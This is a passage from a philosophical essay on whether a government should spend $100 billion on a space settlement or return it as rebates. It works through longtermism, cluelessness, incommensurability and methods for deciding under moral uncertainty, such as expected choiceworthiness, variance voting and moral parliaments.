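The model with expansion gives little direct support to a settlement programme, because it assumes that humanity will settle the stars if it survives and that the money only improves the chance of survival.

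### How often do long-run effects dominate?

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that the far future outweighs the near future in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. One reason is that most effects fade. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but researchers found no significant economic differences between the most and least damaged areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

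Large effects that do last may be as likely to be bad as good, in which case the possible harms and benefits largely offset each other in an estimate of expected value. Thorstad doubts that anyone can say, even now, whether Rome's sacking of Carthage made the world better. He knows of no study that has tested how well people forecast social changes centuries ahead.

People also can't choose an option they haven't thought of. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would improve the whole course of history, but a donor can't identify them. The best choice among the available charities will therefore usually depend on how much good each charity does soon.

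Thorstad's main exception is the Space Guard Survey, an American project that found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Such asteroids hit Earth about once in 600,000 years, and he assumes an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the survey costs about $42 per life saved, if its warning allows people to prevent the extinction. Thorstad gives a figure of $7, but his lowest estimate of 10^13 future lives implies about $42,000. That is still far below $10 million, so the survey is a much better use of money than a rebate, though mosquito nets would be better still.

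Like the asteroid survey, a settlement could secure humanity's survival for a very long time. But astronomers could calculate orbits and study the craters of past impacts, whereas nobody has built a self-sustaining city beyond Earth. Deudney also argues that expansion into space makes extinction more likely, so the programme might even reduce our chance of survival. It is therefore a much weaker exception than the survey.

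### When nobody knows the odds

Each calculation so far has used a single probability, even if only a guess, but sometimes the evidence does not support any particular number. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no good reason to believe that an act's long-run effects are better or worse than the alternative's.

In a well-known example from James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman a century before the birth of Jesus, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who is born could have consequences this large, and Lenman concludes that we can know very little about which acts have the best results overall.

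Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we need not worry about many such effects. Helping a stranger across the road might delay someone's journey and so lead to the birth of a tyrant, but failing to help is just as likely to do so. Because we have no reason to expect one result more than the other, we can treat the possibilities as balanced. Cases are harder when we have reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, changes population growth, which could help or harm later generations in several ways.

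Both uses of the $100 billion are hard cases of this kind. A settlement programme might provide a refuge, but it might also spread technology for weapons or draw engineers away from making Earth safer. A rebate could help parents invest in their children and might increase trust in government, but it would also raise consumption and pollution, and could encourage politicians to buy votes instead of preparing for disasters. If 10^16 future lives count, and the rebate changed extinction risk by more than 1 in a trillion in either direction, that change would matter more than the direct benefit of the cheques. It is therefore misleading to treat the rebate as a sure benefit and the settlement programme as a gamble, since only the rebate's early effects are nearly certain.

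One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence suggests that the programme could do anything from raising extinction risk by 1 in a billion to lowering it by 1 in a million. With 10^16 lives at stake, its expected effect is between a loss of 10 million lives and a gain of 10 billion. A rule called maximality permits any option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Neither the programme nor the rebate is better at every probability, so the government may choose either.

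Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) shows how little guidance this rule gives. He argues that once we include long-run effects, we may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt either the rule or the claim that we know so little, but choosing one exact probability only hides our ignorance.

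### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Greaves's argument that long-run effects cancel supports ignoring the accidents that decide which particular people meet and have children. Economic growth and new rockets also have long-run effects, but there are reasons to expect a change in one direction or the other, so the argument doesn't justify comparing only the effects the government can foresee.

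If the stakes are as large as Bostrom thinks, even a small difference between the chances of preventing and causing extinction also matters. Suppose the rebate has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing extinction and almost the same chance of causing it. If the two chances differ by a tenth of one percent, the net change in extinction risk is 1 in a trillion, which at those stakes is worth as much as the entire rebate. Thorstad can answer that most policies have even smaller chances of affecting survival. That may be true of a single $294 cheque, but it is less obvious for $100 billion in cheques.

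There are also possibilities nobody has imagined, which philosophers discuss as "unawareness". Tarsney notes that the existential risks we worry about most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago. An official in 1926 could not have given a probability to nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, and today's officials may be missing equally important dangers. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that our hypotheses about the far future are so coarse and incomplete that we often can't say whether an act improves it in expectation.

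Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed "bracketing" as a way to decide when we can't assess all the effects of our options. Roughly, if we are clueless about how our options affect some people, we set those effects aside and choose according to the effects we can assess. For example, a doctor may treat a patient in pain because the treatment helps the patient, even though its effects on people in the year 5000 are unknown.

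If we cannot assess the far-future effects of either option, bracketing sets them aside and favours the rebate over the settlement programme, because cheques plainly help some people now and the settlement's main benefits lie in the far future. A supporter of settlement can object that the programme's purpose is to help humanity survive, and that we have more evidence about that effect than about the remote effects of a cheque. The answer then depends on how much evidence we need before we may count an effect, and bracketing does not settle that. Bracketing also favours mosquito nets over the rebate, so it does not show that the rebate is the best use of the money.

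## Are the two goods comparable at all?

Comparing a settlement programme with 10,000 statistical lives assumes that one scale can measure both uses of the money. Many people doubt this because they think a cheque and the survival of humanity differ too much in kind for anyone to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

Some people who say the two goods can't be compared mean that they are incommensurable, or that no common unit measures both. The Pythagoreans found that no length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. But the diagonal is still longer, as Andersson and Herlitz (2022) note in *Value Incommensurability*. A government could likewise know that one use of the money is better without being able to say by how much. A stronger claim is that neither use is better and they aren't equally good either. A weaker claim is that one use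 is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which.

Any comparison also has to specify in what respect one option is better. The rebate is plainly better for this winter's heating bills, and the settlement for the chance of living on Mars. The dispute is about which is the better use of public money, all things considered.

### What a settlement offers besides wellbeing

Whether the two goods are comparable is most in doubt if a settlement would provide goods that totals of wellbeing leave out. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Many would refuse to spend their lives in it, which suggests that they want to discover and accomplish things, not just feel as if they had.

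Settlers might learn whether life ever arose on Mars, and a city there would be one of the hardest things people have ever built. Some philosophers count knowledge and achievement as parts of wellbeing, even when they bring no pleasure. On that view, much of this benefit would go to a few thousand scientists, engineers and settlers. If knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves, apart from anyone's wellbeing, it matters less who has them. Robots could gather most of the knowledge for far less money, but the achievement of building a settlement would require settlers.

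The survival of humanity may also matter for reasons other than the number of lives. Billions of people will die whether or not humanity survives. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, others will outlive them only if humanity survives.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks why humanity's survival matters so much to us. Suppose you will live a normal life span, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent, even though they would not live to see it, and few would add up the joy and suffering it would prevent before deciding whether it was bad.

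Scheffler expects many projects to lose their point. Cancer researchers carry on although they may die before anyone finds a cure, but they might well stop if nobody would live long enough to benefit. The same goes for any project whose success is far off, or whose value lies in helping many people over a long time, which includes much of science, politics and construction. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own, because so much of what we care about depends on their survival.

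Part of the horror is that our friends and children would die. Another version of the case removes this by supposing that humans have become infertile but everyone alive lives out a normal life. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that quite so much would lose its point, since people might still value music or friendship for its own sake.

If Scheffler is even partly right, people alive today have a stake in later generations, and someone who holds a person-affecting view can count it. A city on Mars would preserve some of the value that people's work loses in his asteroid scenario, since a cure for cancer would still help the settlers. But the benefit to living people depends on their confidence that humanity will go on. Most already take that for granted, so cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in a million would not change how anyone feels about their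 work.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more happy people would live. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, regardless of how living people feel. Someone who loves a great painting wants it to last but does not need there to be as many paintings as possible. Similarly, valuing humanity for its own sake gives us a reason to prevent extinction but no reason to fill the galaxy.

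On Frick's view, then, a lasting city of a million people could secure most of what matters, and estimates of 10^16 future lives become much less important. But we used those estimates to put a number on the value of survival, and Frick's view gives no other figure to compare with the money returned to taxpayers.

Frick ends with a case in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the people before it. *'Humanity'*, a later paper on extinction, quotes his conclusion that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If he is right, a settlement would need libraries, languages and teachers, as well as an air supply, to preserve humanity in this fuller sense.

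Contractualists may reject this kind of value. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that they cannot count the loss of civilisation as a reason against extinction, though they can count pain, early death and psychological trauma. The despair Scheffler describes would presumably count as trauma, so a contractualist could share his concern without sharing Frick's. Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually.

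### Do such goods have a price?

When a good has no market price, economists often ask people what they would pay for it. By this measure, the settlement programme would be worth more than the rebate if residents said they would pay more than $294 on average.

It is less clear what the answers measure, because a poor person who cares deeply may offer less than a rich one who is mildly curious. The answers also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept. Their wealth limits what people can offer to ensure that humanity outlives them, but many would refuse any sum to let it die out after their death.

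Answers also vary very little with quantity. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People might offer about the same for a 1-in-a-million cut in extinction risk as for one a thousand times larger. Such answers show support for a cause but not what a particular programme is worth. Whether public accounts should include such moral concerns at all is a separate question.

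Some people refuse to name a price, and researchers often discard their replies as protests. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought a refusal could be reasonable. If a stranger offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you will probably be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He did not think that companionship is worth more than money, or that people who take the money act against reason.

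This argument is hard to extend to a space programme. Congress decides every year how much to spend on NASA, and this doesn't show that its members can't value exploration. People who would never sell their lives still put a price on small risks of dying, and a government can likewise put a price on better odds of survival. A settlement programme could therefore cost too much even if survival itself is beyond price.

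### Six dollars more

If neither the rebate nor the programme seems better after careful thought, they may still not be equally good. To test whether they are, suppose the rebate rises from $294 to $300. The larger rebate is better than the smaller one, so if the original options were equally good, the larger rebate must also be better than the programme. If it still doesn't seem better, the original options were not equally good.

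This is the small-improvement argument. It works just as well with an extra cent, so it still holds if someone adds up the benefits and objects that $6 for every resident is not a small improvement, because it comes to about $2 billion, or 200 statistical lives.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. A rebate of $1 a head is clearly worse than the programme, and one of $100,000 is clearly better. If adding a dollar can never turn a worse rebate into a better one, then some rebate between those amounts must be neither better nor worse than the programme. That rebate can't be exactly as good as the programme either, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so adding a dollar would turn a worse rebate into a better one.

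### Ignorance or incomparability?

Perhaps one option is better and we just don't know which. Ignorance explains much of the difficulty, since nobody knows whether children could grow up on Mars or how far $100 billion would reduce the risk of extinction. If the choice would become easy once you knew everything each policy would do, then ignorance is the only problem.

Many people would probably still hesitate. They might know the facts but not the values, though Chang doubts that this explains every such case. Suppose coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than tea, and slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you have failed to learn about your own taste. Nobody can judge public spending with the authority they have over their own taste, so her other example is closer. A university committee thoroughly studies the work of two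 philosophers and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a ranking. However, nobody has yet been able to study a settlement on Mars that thoroughly.

Raz argued that two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better. In that case, learning more won't reveal a ranking, because there isn't one.

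Chang replies that very different goods are often comparable when one is tiny and the other is large. A programme that made humanity's survival certain would be better than a rebate of $1 per resident. A rebate of $100,000 per resident, which would change most residents' lives, would be better than a token mission to leave a plaque on Mars. So a difference in kind is not enough to make the two goods incomparable.

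She tries to extend this to the difficult cases in between with a chaining argument. We can start with the $1 rebate and the programme that makes survival certain, lower the programme's chance of success a little at a time to the real figure, then raise the rebate a dollar at a time to $294. If the options are comparable before one of these small changes, it seems they must be comparable after it, so the real options would be comparable too. But the small-improvement argument has already ruled out "better", "worse" and "equally good". She concludes that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par".

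She accepts that the argument doesn't always work. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If you have 10 units of wellbeing and I have 9 in the first outcome, and you have 9 and I have 10 in the second, neither is better under this rule. But if you get one more unit in the second outcome, it becomes better than the first, so a small change has made the two comparable. A government that refused to weigh present people's losses against future people's gains would be following a rule of this kind. A gradual change can also introduce a new consideration, as when cheques become large enough to lift people out of poverty.

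Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The steps from certain survival to a small chance of survival could mislead us in the same way. Chang anticipated the problem and argued that comparability doesn't come in degrees, but Elson thinks her defence covers only one of two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. The extreme cases refute the claim that money and survival can never be compared, but they don't show how a $294 cheque compares with a programme that will probably fail.

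### Is "better" simply vague?

John Broome defends a simpler explanation in Andersson and Herlitz's book. Some colours are clearly redder than a given orange, some are clearly not, and others are borderline. In the same way, a strong enough settlement programme would definitely be better than a $294 rebate, and a weak enough one would definitely be worse. For programmes in between, it is indeterminate which is better, and adding $6 to the rebate need not settle it.

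Broome considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. For the rebate, these might be all the reasonable exchange rates between cash and a lower risk of extinction. The rebate is better at some of these rates and worse at others. One option is definitely better only if it is better at every acceptable rate.

Chang objects to the vagueness explanation because we can settle a borderline case by tossing a coin. If a man is borderline bald, we can call him bald on heads and not bald on tails, but two people who disagree about which of two acts is morally better have a real dispute that a coin can't settle. Chang applies this test only where nothing depends on the answer, because even baldness would be worth arguing about if it were taxed. The test is therefore hard to apply to a budget, where $100 billion depends on the answer. Vagueness seems to me the better explanation here,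 because everyone already accepts that words like "better" can be vague, and parity requires a further relation between values.

### Which choices remain permissible?

| Source of the difficulty | Is either use of the money better? | What may the government choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Possibly, but nobody knows which | Whichever the best evidence favours |
| Incomparability | No | Either, according to Raz; according to Chang, reason can't justify either |
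| Parity | No | Either |
| Vagueness | Not definitely | Neither choice is definitely wrong |

The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if no available alternative is better. This rule permits both the rebate and the settlement programme if neither is better than the other, but it still excludes many other choices. A refund that goes only to net taxpayers does less good than an equal payment to everyone, so the rule excludes it regardless of how the settlement compares with either. If refuges on Earth would protect humanity better for the same money, with no offsetting drawbacks, the rule would exclude the settlement programme too. Supporters who say that survival can't be valued in money therefore still have to show that a city on Mars is a good way to protect humanity.

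A series of permissible choices can also end badly. Suppose Congress turns down a well-designed settlement programme and chooses the rebate. It reconsiders before the cheques go out, but by then the best engineers have left and only a weaker programme is available. If the rebate isn't better than the weaker programme either, switching is also permissible. Congress then ends up with the weaker programme when it could have had the well-designed one for the same money.

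Repeatedly switching between the two plans could waste much of the money. If each switch cost $5 billion in cancelled contracts and administration, and that loss never made switching the worse choice, ten switches would reduce $100 billion to $50 billion. That would pay for cheques of $147 or half the original programme. Abandoned plans can cost this much. NASA had spent about $9 billion on Constellation, an earlier programme to return astronauts to the Moon, when President Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010.

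Broome thinks vagueness best explains what goes wrong. On any precise meaning of "better", if the strong programme was not better than the rebate, the weak programme was worse than the rebate. So Congress must have made a mistake in one of its two choices, even if there is no fact about which one was the mistake.

If the options are on a par, each choice Congress made may have been faultless at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang's remedy is that people can commit to one option and so create a new reason to stick with it. Such a commitment is harder for a legislature whose majority may change every two years.

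### Would dividing the money help?

An even split would send every resident $147 and put $50 billion into settlement. This is a third option, and it may be just as hard to rank against the other two. It could also be clearly worse, by expected value, than tossing a coin between the full rebate and the full programme. Suppose $100 billion would buy a 1% chance of a self-sustaining city and $50 billion only a 0.1% chance, because half a city can't survive alone. The coin toss would then give a 0.5% chance of a city and the same $147 per resident on average.

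Incommensurability makes gambles puzzling too. Suppose a coin toss decides what gets funded. One plan funds the rebate on heads and the programme on tails. Another funds the programme on heads and the rebate on tails, and adds $1 billion to whichever it funds. The philosopher Caspar Hare would choose the second plan, because it offers the same chance of each option and is sure to deliver $1 billion more. Yet if adding $1 billion to either option is too little to make it better than the other, the second plan does not give a better result on heads or on tails. Philosophers still disagree about whether it would be irrational to reject Hare's choice.

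Dividing the money makes more sense when a small share can do a lot. Spending $5 billion on research into whether children could grow up healthy on Mars would reduce each cheque by about $15, to $279. The research would be worth little if no government would build a city there regardless of the results. People would still have to weigh the research against cash, but those who can't say whether a settlement programme is worth $294 to each resident may find it easier to say whether the research is worth $15.

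## What should be done when moral theories disagree?

The total view and person-affecting views can rank the rebate and the settlement programme in opposite orders even when their supporters agree about every fact. A government that doesn't know which view is right still has to pass a budget. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do to people now and later, but not how to weigh the two groups' interests. They call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is right rather than about the facts.

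Suppose an official has 95% credence, or degree of belief, in a present-centred theory that counts only people now alive, and 5% in the total view, which also counts people who might live later. On the first theory, the rebate is worth 100 and the settlement programme 5. On the total view, the rebate is still worth 100, but the programme is worth 10,000 because of those possible future people. These values measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, and already allow for the chance that the programme fails.

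### Treating theories like outcomes

MacAskill and his co-authors would multiply each theory's number by the credence in that theory and choose the option with the highest total, its expected choiceworthiness. The programme scores

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 504.75

and the rebate scores 100. The programme wins even though the official is 95% sure that the rebate is twenty times as good. It would win at any credence in the total view above 0.95%.

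People already handle other uncertainty this way, including about things that could not have been otherwise. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral questions differently.

Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) defends the main rival, a simpler rule under which the official would follow the most credible theory and return the money to taxpayers. The rule needs no common scale for comparing the theories, and they argue that it gives consistent choices over time.

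But its answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the present-centred theory has 20 versions, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the poor. If the official finds them equally plausible, each gets a credence of 4.75%, and the total view becomes the favourite at 5%. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two versions as one theory only if the official is certain never to face a choice on which they differ, so versions with different welfare weights would count as separate theories. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem and favours the rebate. Gustafsson himself argued in 2022 that following one's favourite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, on every theory one takes seriously.

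Both rules also ignore how much is at stake, which matters most when there is a third option. Suppose $100 billion of safeguards on Earth, such as vaccine research, would be worth 90 on the present-centred theory and 9,000 on the total view. The safeguards are second best on both theories, so neither rule can choose them, even though their expected choiceworthiness of 535.5 is the highest of the three options.

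### Giving each theory an equal say

Expected choiceworthiness gives most influence to the theory with the largest numbers. If the theories have no common scale, those numbers can't be compared, and MacAskill and colleagues propose a method they call variance voting. It rescales each theory's numbers so that they are equally spread out:

rescaled value = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

With two options, the better one on each theory always scores +1 and the worse one −1. The rebate therefore gets 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the programme gets −0.9. Changing the 10,000 to 10 billion would make no difference, because with two options the method picks the one that is better on theories with more total credence.

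With three options, the size of the differences within each theory starts to matter. With the safeguards included, the rebate scores 0.71, the safeguards 0.59 and the settlement programme −1.30. The safeguards would score highest if the credence in the total view rose above about 10.5%, because they are nearly as good as the rebate on the present-centred theory.

The method's inventors admit that an option nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose we replace the safeguards with a plan to conscript residents to build the Martian city, worth −10,000 on the present-centred theory and 5,000 on the total view. The plan scores so badly on the present-centred theory that rescaling shrinks that theory's gap between the rebate and the voluntary programme almost to nothing. The voluntary programme now beats the rebate by 0.72 to 0.62. Rescaling over every conceivable option would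 prevent this, but nobody could do the calculation.

### Bargaining over the budget

Another approach is to imagine a parliament where each moral theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain with each other. Bostrom (2009) offered this as a metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest a voting rule for it. Delegates may negotiate before they vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

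The official's parliament has 95 present-centred delegates and five who hold the total view. Without a deal, there is a 5% chance that all the money goes to settlement. The majority would then lose 95 points, so its expected loss is 4.75 points. If the value of each use is proportional to the money spent on it, putting $5 billion into settlement and $95 billion into cheques of $279 gives each group the same expected value as this lottery. Delegates who dislike gambling would prefer the split.

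In Newberry and Ord's variant, the delegates negotiate as if the lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. The majority still has a reason to compromise, but there is no risk of choosing something nearly everyone opposes. If the money couldn't be divided, the delegates would have no deal to make and the rebate would win.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each group's gain is measured from a fallback, the result if talks fail. The gains are then raised to the power of the credences and multiplied together, and the best deal is the one with the largest product. If x is the share spent on settlement and the fallback is the worst result for each group, the product is

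(95 × (1 − x))^0.95 × (9,900 × x)^0.05.

The product is largest when x is 0.05, so $5 billion again goes to settlement. The 9,900 multiplies the product by the same factor whatever x is, so a larger estimate of the future's value wouldn't increase the programme's funding.

Once the safeguards are added, the split depends heavily on the fallback. The formula gives safeguards $47.5 billion if the fallback is the worst result for each group, but only $7.7 billion if it is the lottery. In both cases, the rest goes into cheques and settlement gets nothing.

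| Method | Rebate or settlement | With safeguards on Earth as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Settlement | Safeguards |
| Favourite theory | Rebate | Rebate |
| Variance voting | Rebate | Rebate |
| Bargaining | $95 billion in cheques, $5 billion for settlement | $52–92 billion in cheques, the rest for safeguards |

Newberry and Ord think a moral parliament fits our intuitions about compromise better than maximising expected choiceworthiness, which tends to pick extremes. A compromise worth 50 on the present-centred theory and 5,000 on the total view would never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever credence we gave each theory. However, tossing a coin to choose between the rebate and the programme would be worth 52.5 and 5,050 respectively, which is better on both theories. Unless gambling is itself bad on one of the theories, that is a good reason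 to reject the compromise.

Parliaments can also have majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank the rebate first, safeguards second and settlement last. Another third rank safeguards first, then settlement, then the rebate, and the rest rank settlement first, then the rebate, then safeguards. Two-thirds would then choose the rebate over safeguards, safeguards over settlement, and settlement over the rebate. Newberry and Ord accept such cycles as almost unavoidable in a method that stops theories with enormous stakes from dominating. An early version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* tentatively favoured expected choiceworthiness, but the published paper leaves the question open.

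### Do the theories share a unit?

The official treats a point on one theory as equal to a point on the other. Multiplying both present-centred values by 5.5 makes the rebate worth 550 and the programme 27.5. The present-centred theory still ranks every option and gamble in the same order, but the rebate now has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 528 to 526.

Sceptics think no fact determines which set of numbers is right. A theory's ranking of gambles shows whether one difference in value is twice another, but it doesn't fix a unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Even similar theories can be hard to compare. If one counts everyone's wellbeing equally and another gives priority to the worse off, the second might give more weight than the first to poor people's gains, or less weight to rich people's gains. An analyst using welfare weights faces the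 same problem when picking a reference income.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are still natural. One of their examples, which is close to the official's case, compares a theory that counts only present people's wellbeing with a total view that counts everyone's in the same way. The two agree about every choice that affects only present people, so it makes sense to give those choices the same stakes on each. This is why the rebate is worth 100 on both theories.

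However, an official's reasons for holding the present-centred theory matter. The official might think that living people count for as much as they do on the total view and unborn people count for nothing, which supports the shared unit. Or the official might think that living people have a special claim on us, in addition to the value of their wellbeing. Benefits to them would then count for more than they do on the total view, and if they counted for 5.5 times as much, the rebate would be the better choice.

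A third theory can sometimes make it possible to compare two others. Suppose another official is unsure whether only wellbeing matters, only the survival of humanity for its own sake, or both. If the official knows how to weigh wellbeing against survival when both matter, they can use the same weights to compare the two simpler theories.

Some philosophers think variance voting is the true measure of how theories compare, not just a fallback. In the two-option example, the gap between the options is 95 points on one theory and 9,900 on the total view, so equalising the gaps shrinks every point on the total view by a factor of about 104. Someone who came to accept the total view would then have to conclude that a cheque to a living person mattered about a hundredth as much as they had thought. MacAskill and his co-authors reject this view and use variance voting only for theories that can't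 be compared. On their account, the official should use the shared unit, which favours the programme over the rebate.

### When the theory with the highest stakes wins

On the total view, the programme's value increases with the number of future people, so the programme can beat the rebate even at a lower credence in that view. If the programme is worth V on the total view, the credence needed is roughly 95 ÷ V. When V is 10,000, this is about 1 in 105. If a thousand times as many people might live, it falls to about 1 in 105,000.

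This is an instance of a general result. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly leads to the choices that are best according to the total view and critical-level views, even if we have low credence in those views.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the extreme case of a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but cut average happiness from 1 to 0.5. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion units, so the total view favors the policy. The average view, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, opposes it because the average would fall by half a unit. If a unit counts the same on both views, the policy has the higher expected value unless one is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. Hedden thinks this conclusion is crazy,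 but according to MacAskill and colleagues, Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept it.

The case for accepting this swamping is that a small chance of a very great wrong ought to influence a conscientious person. A driver should slow down before a blind corner even if there is probably nobody behind it, and the official's 5% credence in the total view is hardly negligible. But Hedden's result depends on setting the total and average views equal in a world with one person. If they were set equal in a world of 10^100 people, the average view would dominate nearly every real decision. The swamping is therefore only as credible as the choice of unit. This is a bigger problem when comparing the total view with the average view than with the present-centred view, where the natural unit is clearer.

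High stakes can also count against a settlement. Suppose the official moves one percentage point of credence from the present-centred theory to a theory that gives great weight to suffering. This theory values the programme at −100,000 because some of the extra lives would be terrible, so the programme's expected choiceworthiness drops from 505 to −495. An official who lets a 5% credence in the total view decide the result can't consistently ignore the suffering-focused theory because its credence is only 1%. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that we should give extra weight to relieving suffering when we are morally uncertain, since some reasonable views treat it as more important than promoting happiness and none treat it as less important.

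Uncertainty among population views has milder effects. Splitting credence between the total view and a critical-level view works like adopting a lower critical level. With the critical level of 30 used earlier, a settler whose life in the tunnels is worth 25 adds 25 on the total view and subtracts 5 on the critical-level view. With credence split equally, the settler adds 10 in expectation. The life would count as a loss only if credence in the critical-level view exceeded 83%.

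The method fails when theories have infinite stakes. Suppose the official has some credence in a theory on which funding the settlement is infinitely wrong, and some in another on which it is infinitely right. The programme then has no defined expected value. If the official has similar doubts about the rebate, its expected value is undefined too, so the method can't rank the two. MacAskill and colleagues answer that small chances of infinite outcomes already cause this problem under uncertainty about facts, and that any solution there should also work for moral uncertainty. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. Bargaining avoids the problem because raising a theory's stakes doesn't give it more delegates.

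### Disagreement about pure time preference

Each rate of pure time preference can be treated as a moral theory about how much later people matter. Suppose the official has 95% credence in a rate of 1.5% a year and 5% in a rate of 0.1%. The expected weight of a life t years from now is

0.95 ÷ 1.015^t + 0.05 ÷ 1.001^t.

| Years from now | Expected weight of a life | Share that comes from the 0.1% rate |
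|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.089 | 46% |
| 500 | 0.031 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 99.998% |

The lower rate comes to dominate for the same reason it does when economists average uncertain market returns. But here the doubt is about ethics, so more data on bond yields wouldn't remove it.

As with population, the result depends on where the theories are set equal. The table assumes that a person alive today counts the same at both rates. If the theories were instead set equal for people living a thousand years from now, a person today would have a weight of 2.9 million at the higher rate and 2.7 at the lower rate. The highest rate would then dominate decisions about the present. Setting them equal today is the more natural choice, because people who argue about time preference agree that everyone now alive counts fully and disagree about those who come later. Variance voting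 would again follow the majority in a choice between two options, and the official would mostly ignore benefits more than a few centuries away.

### Attempts to divide real budgets

Private donors have gone further than governments in using such ideas. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, described its policy of "worldview diversification". The organisation puts substantial sums behind each of several moral outlooks it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one it judges best. In 2018 he expected at least half of its money to go to work aimed at the long-term future, and most of the rest to help people alive today and animals. He based these shares on judgement rather than a formula, and some of his reasons were practical, such as diminishing returns within each cause.

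*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, considers a more exact rule, which divides resources among theories in proportion to one's credence in each. A donor torn between global health and future generations gives 60% of her donations to health charities if she has 60% credence in the theory that favours them. Applied to the $100 billion, the rule would give the settlement programme $5 billion. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also divides resources by credence, but then lets agents representing the theories bargain, which can improve on fixed shares. For example, the total view's agent could agree to spend the settlement money on safeguards instead if the present-centred agent added some of its own money.

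Lloyd and Plant developed the idea with Patrick Kaczmarek in a 2025 paper, where they argued that bargaining avoids comparisons between theories and stops the theory with the highest stakes from dominating. They acknowledge that dividing resources in proportion to credence doesn't cover choices between options that can't be split. This limit matters for a space settlement, because $5 billion would not buy a twentieth of a self-sustaining city, though it could pay for the research on raising children there.

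Rethink Priorities released a moral parliament tool in 2024 that lets users try out such rules. Users divide the seats among several outlooks, describe the projects that could be funded, and choose a method of voting or bargaining. With the same seats and projects, maximising expected choiceworthiness funds only one project until its returns fall below another's, while bargaining tends to spread the money. The tool makes it easy to see which assumptions most affect a result, but it can't show which method is correct, because there is no independent record of correct budgets to check the results against.

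### Should moral doubt change the decision at all?

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think that uncertainty about morality has no bearing on what one ought to do. On their view, it doesn't matter that the official is 95% confident in the present-centred theory and 5% confident in the total view. The government should send out the cheques if the present-centred theory is true, but not if the total view is true.

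Part of Harman's case is that people who believe a wrong act is required are still to blame for doing it, because they don't care enough about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who has tried as hard as possible to identify those features, and failed, has done all we can expect.

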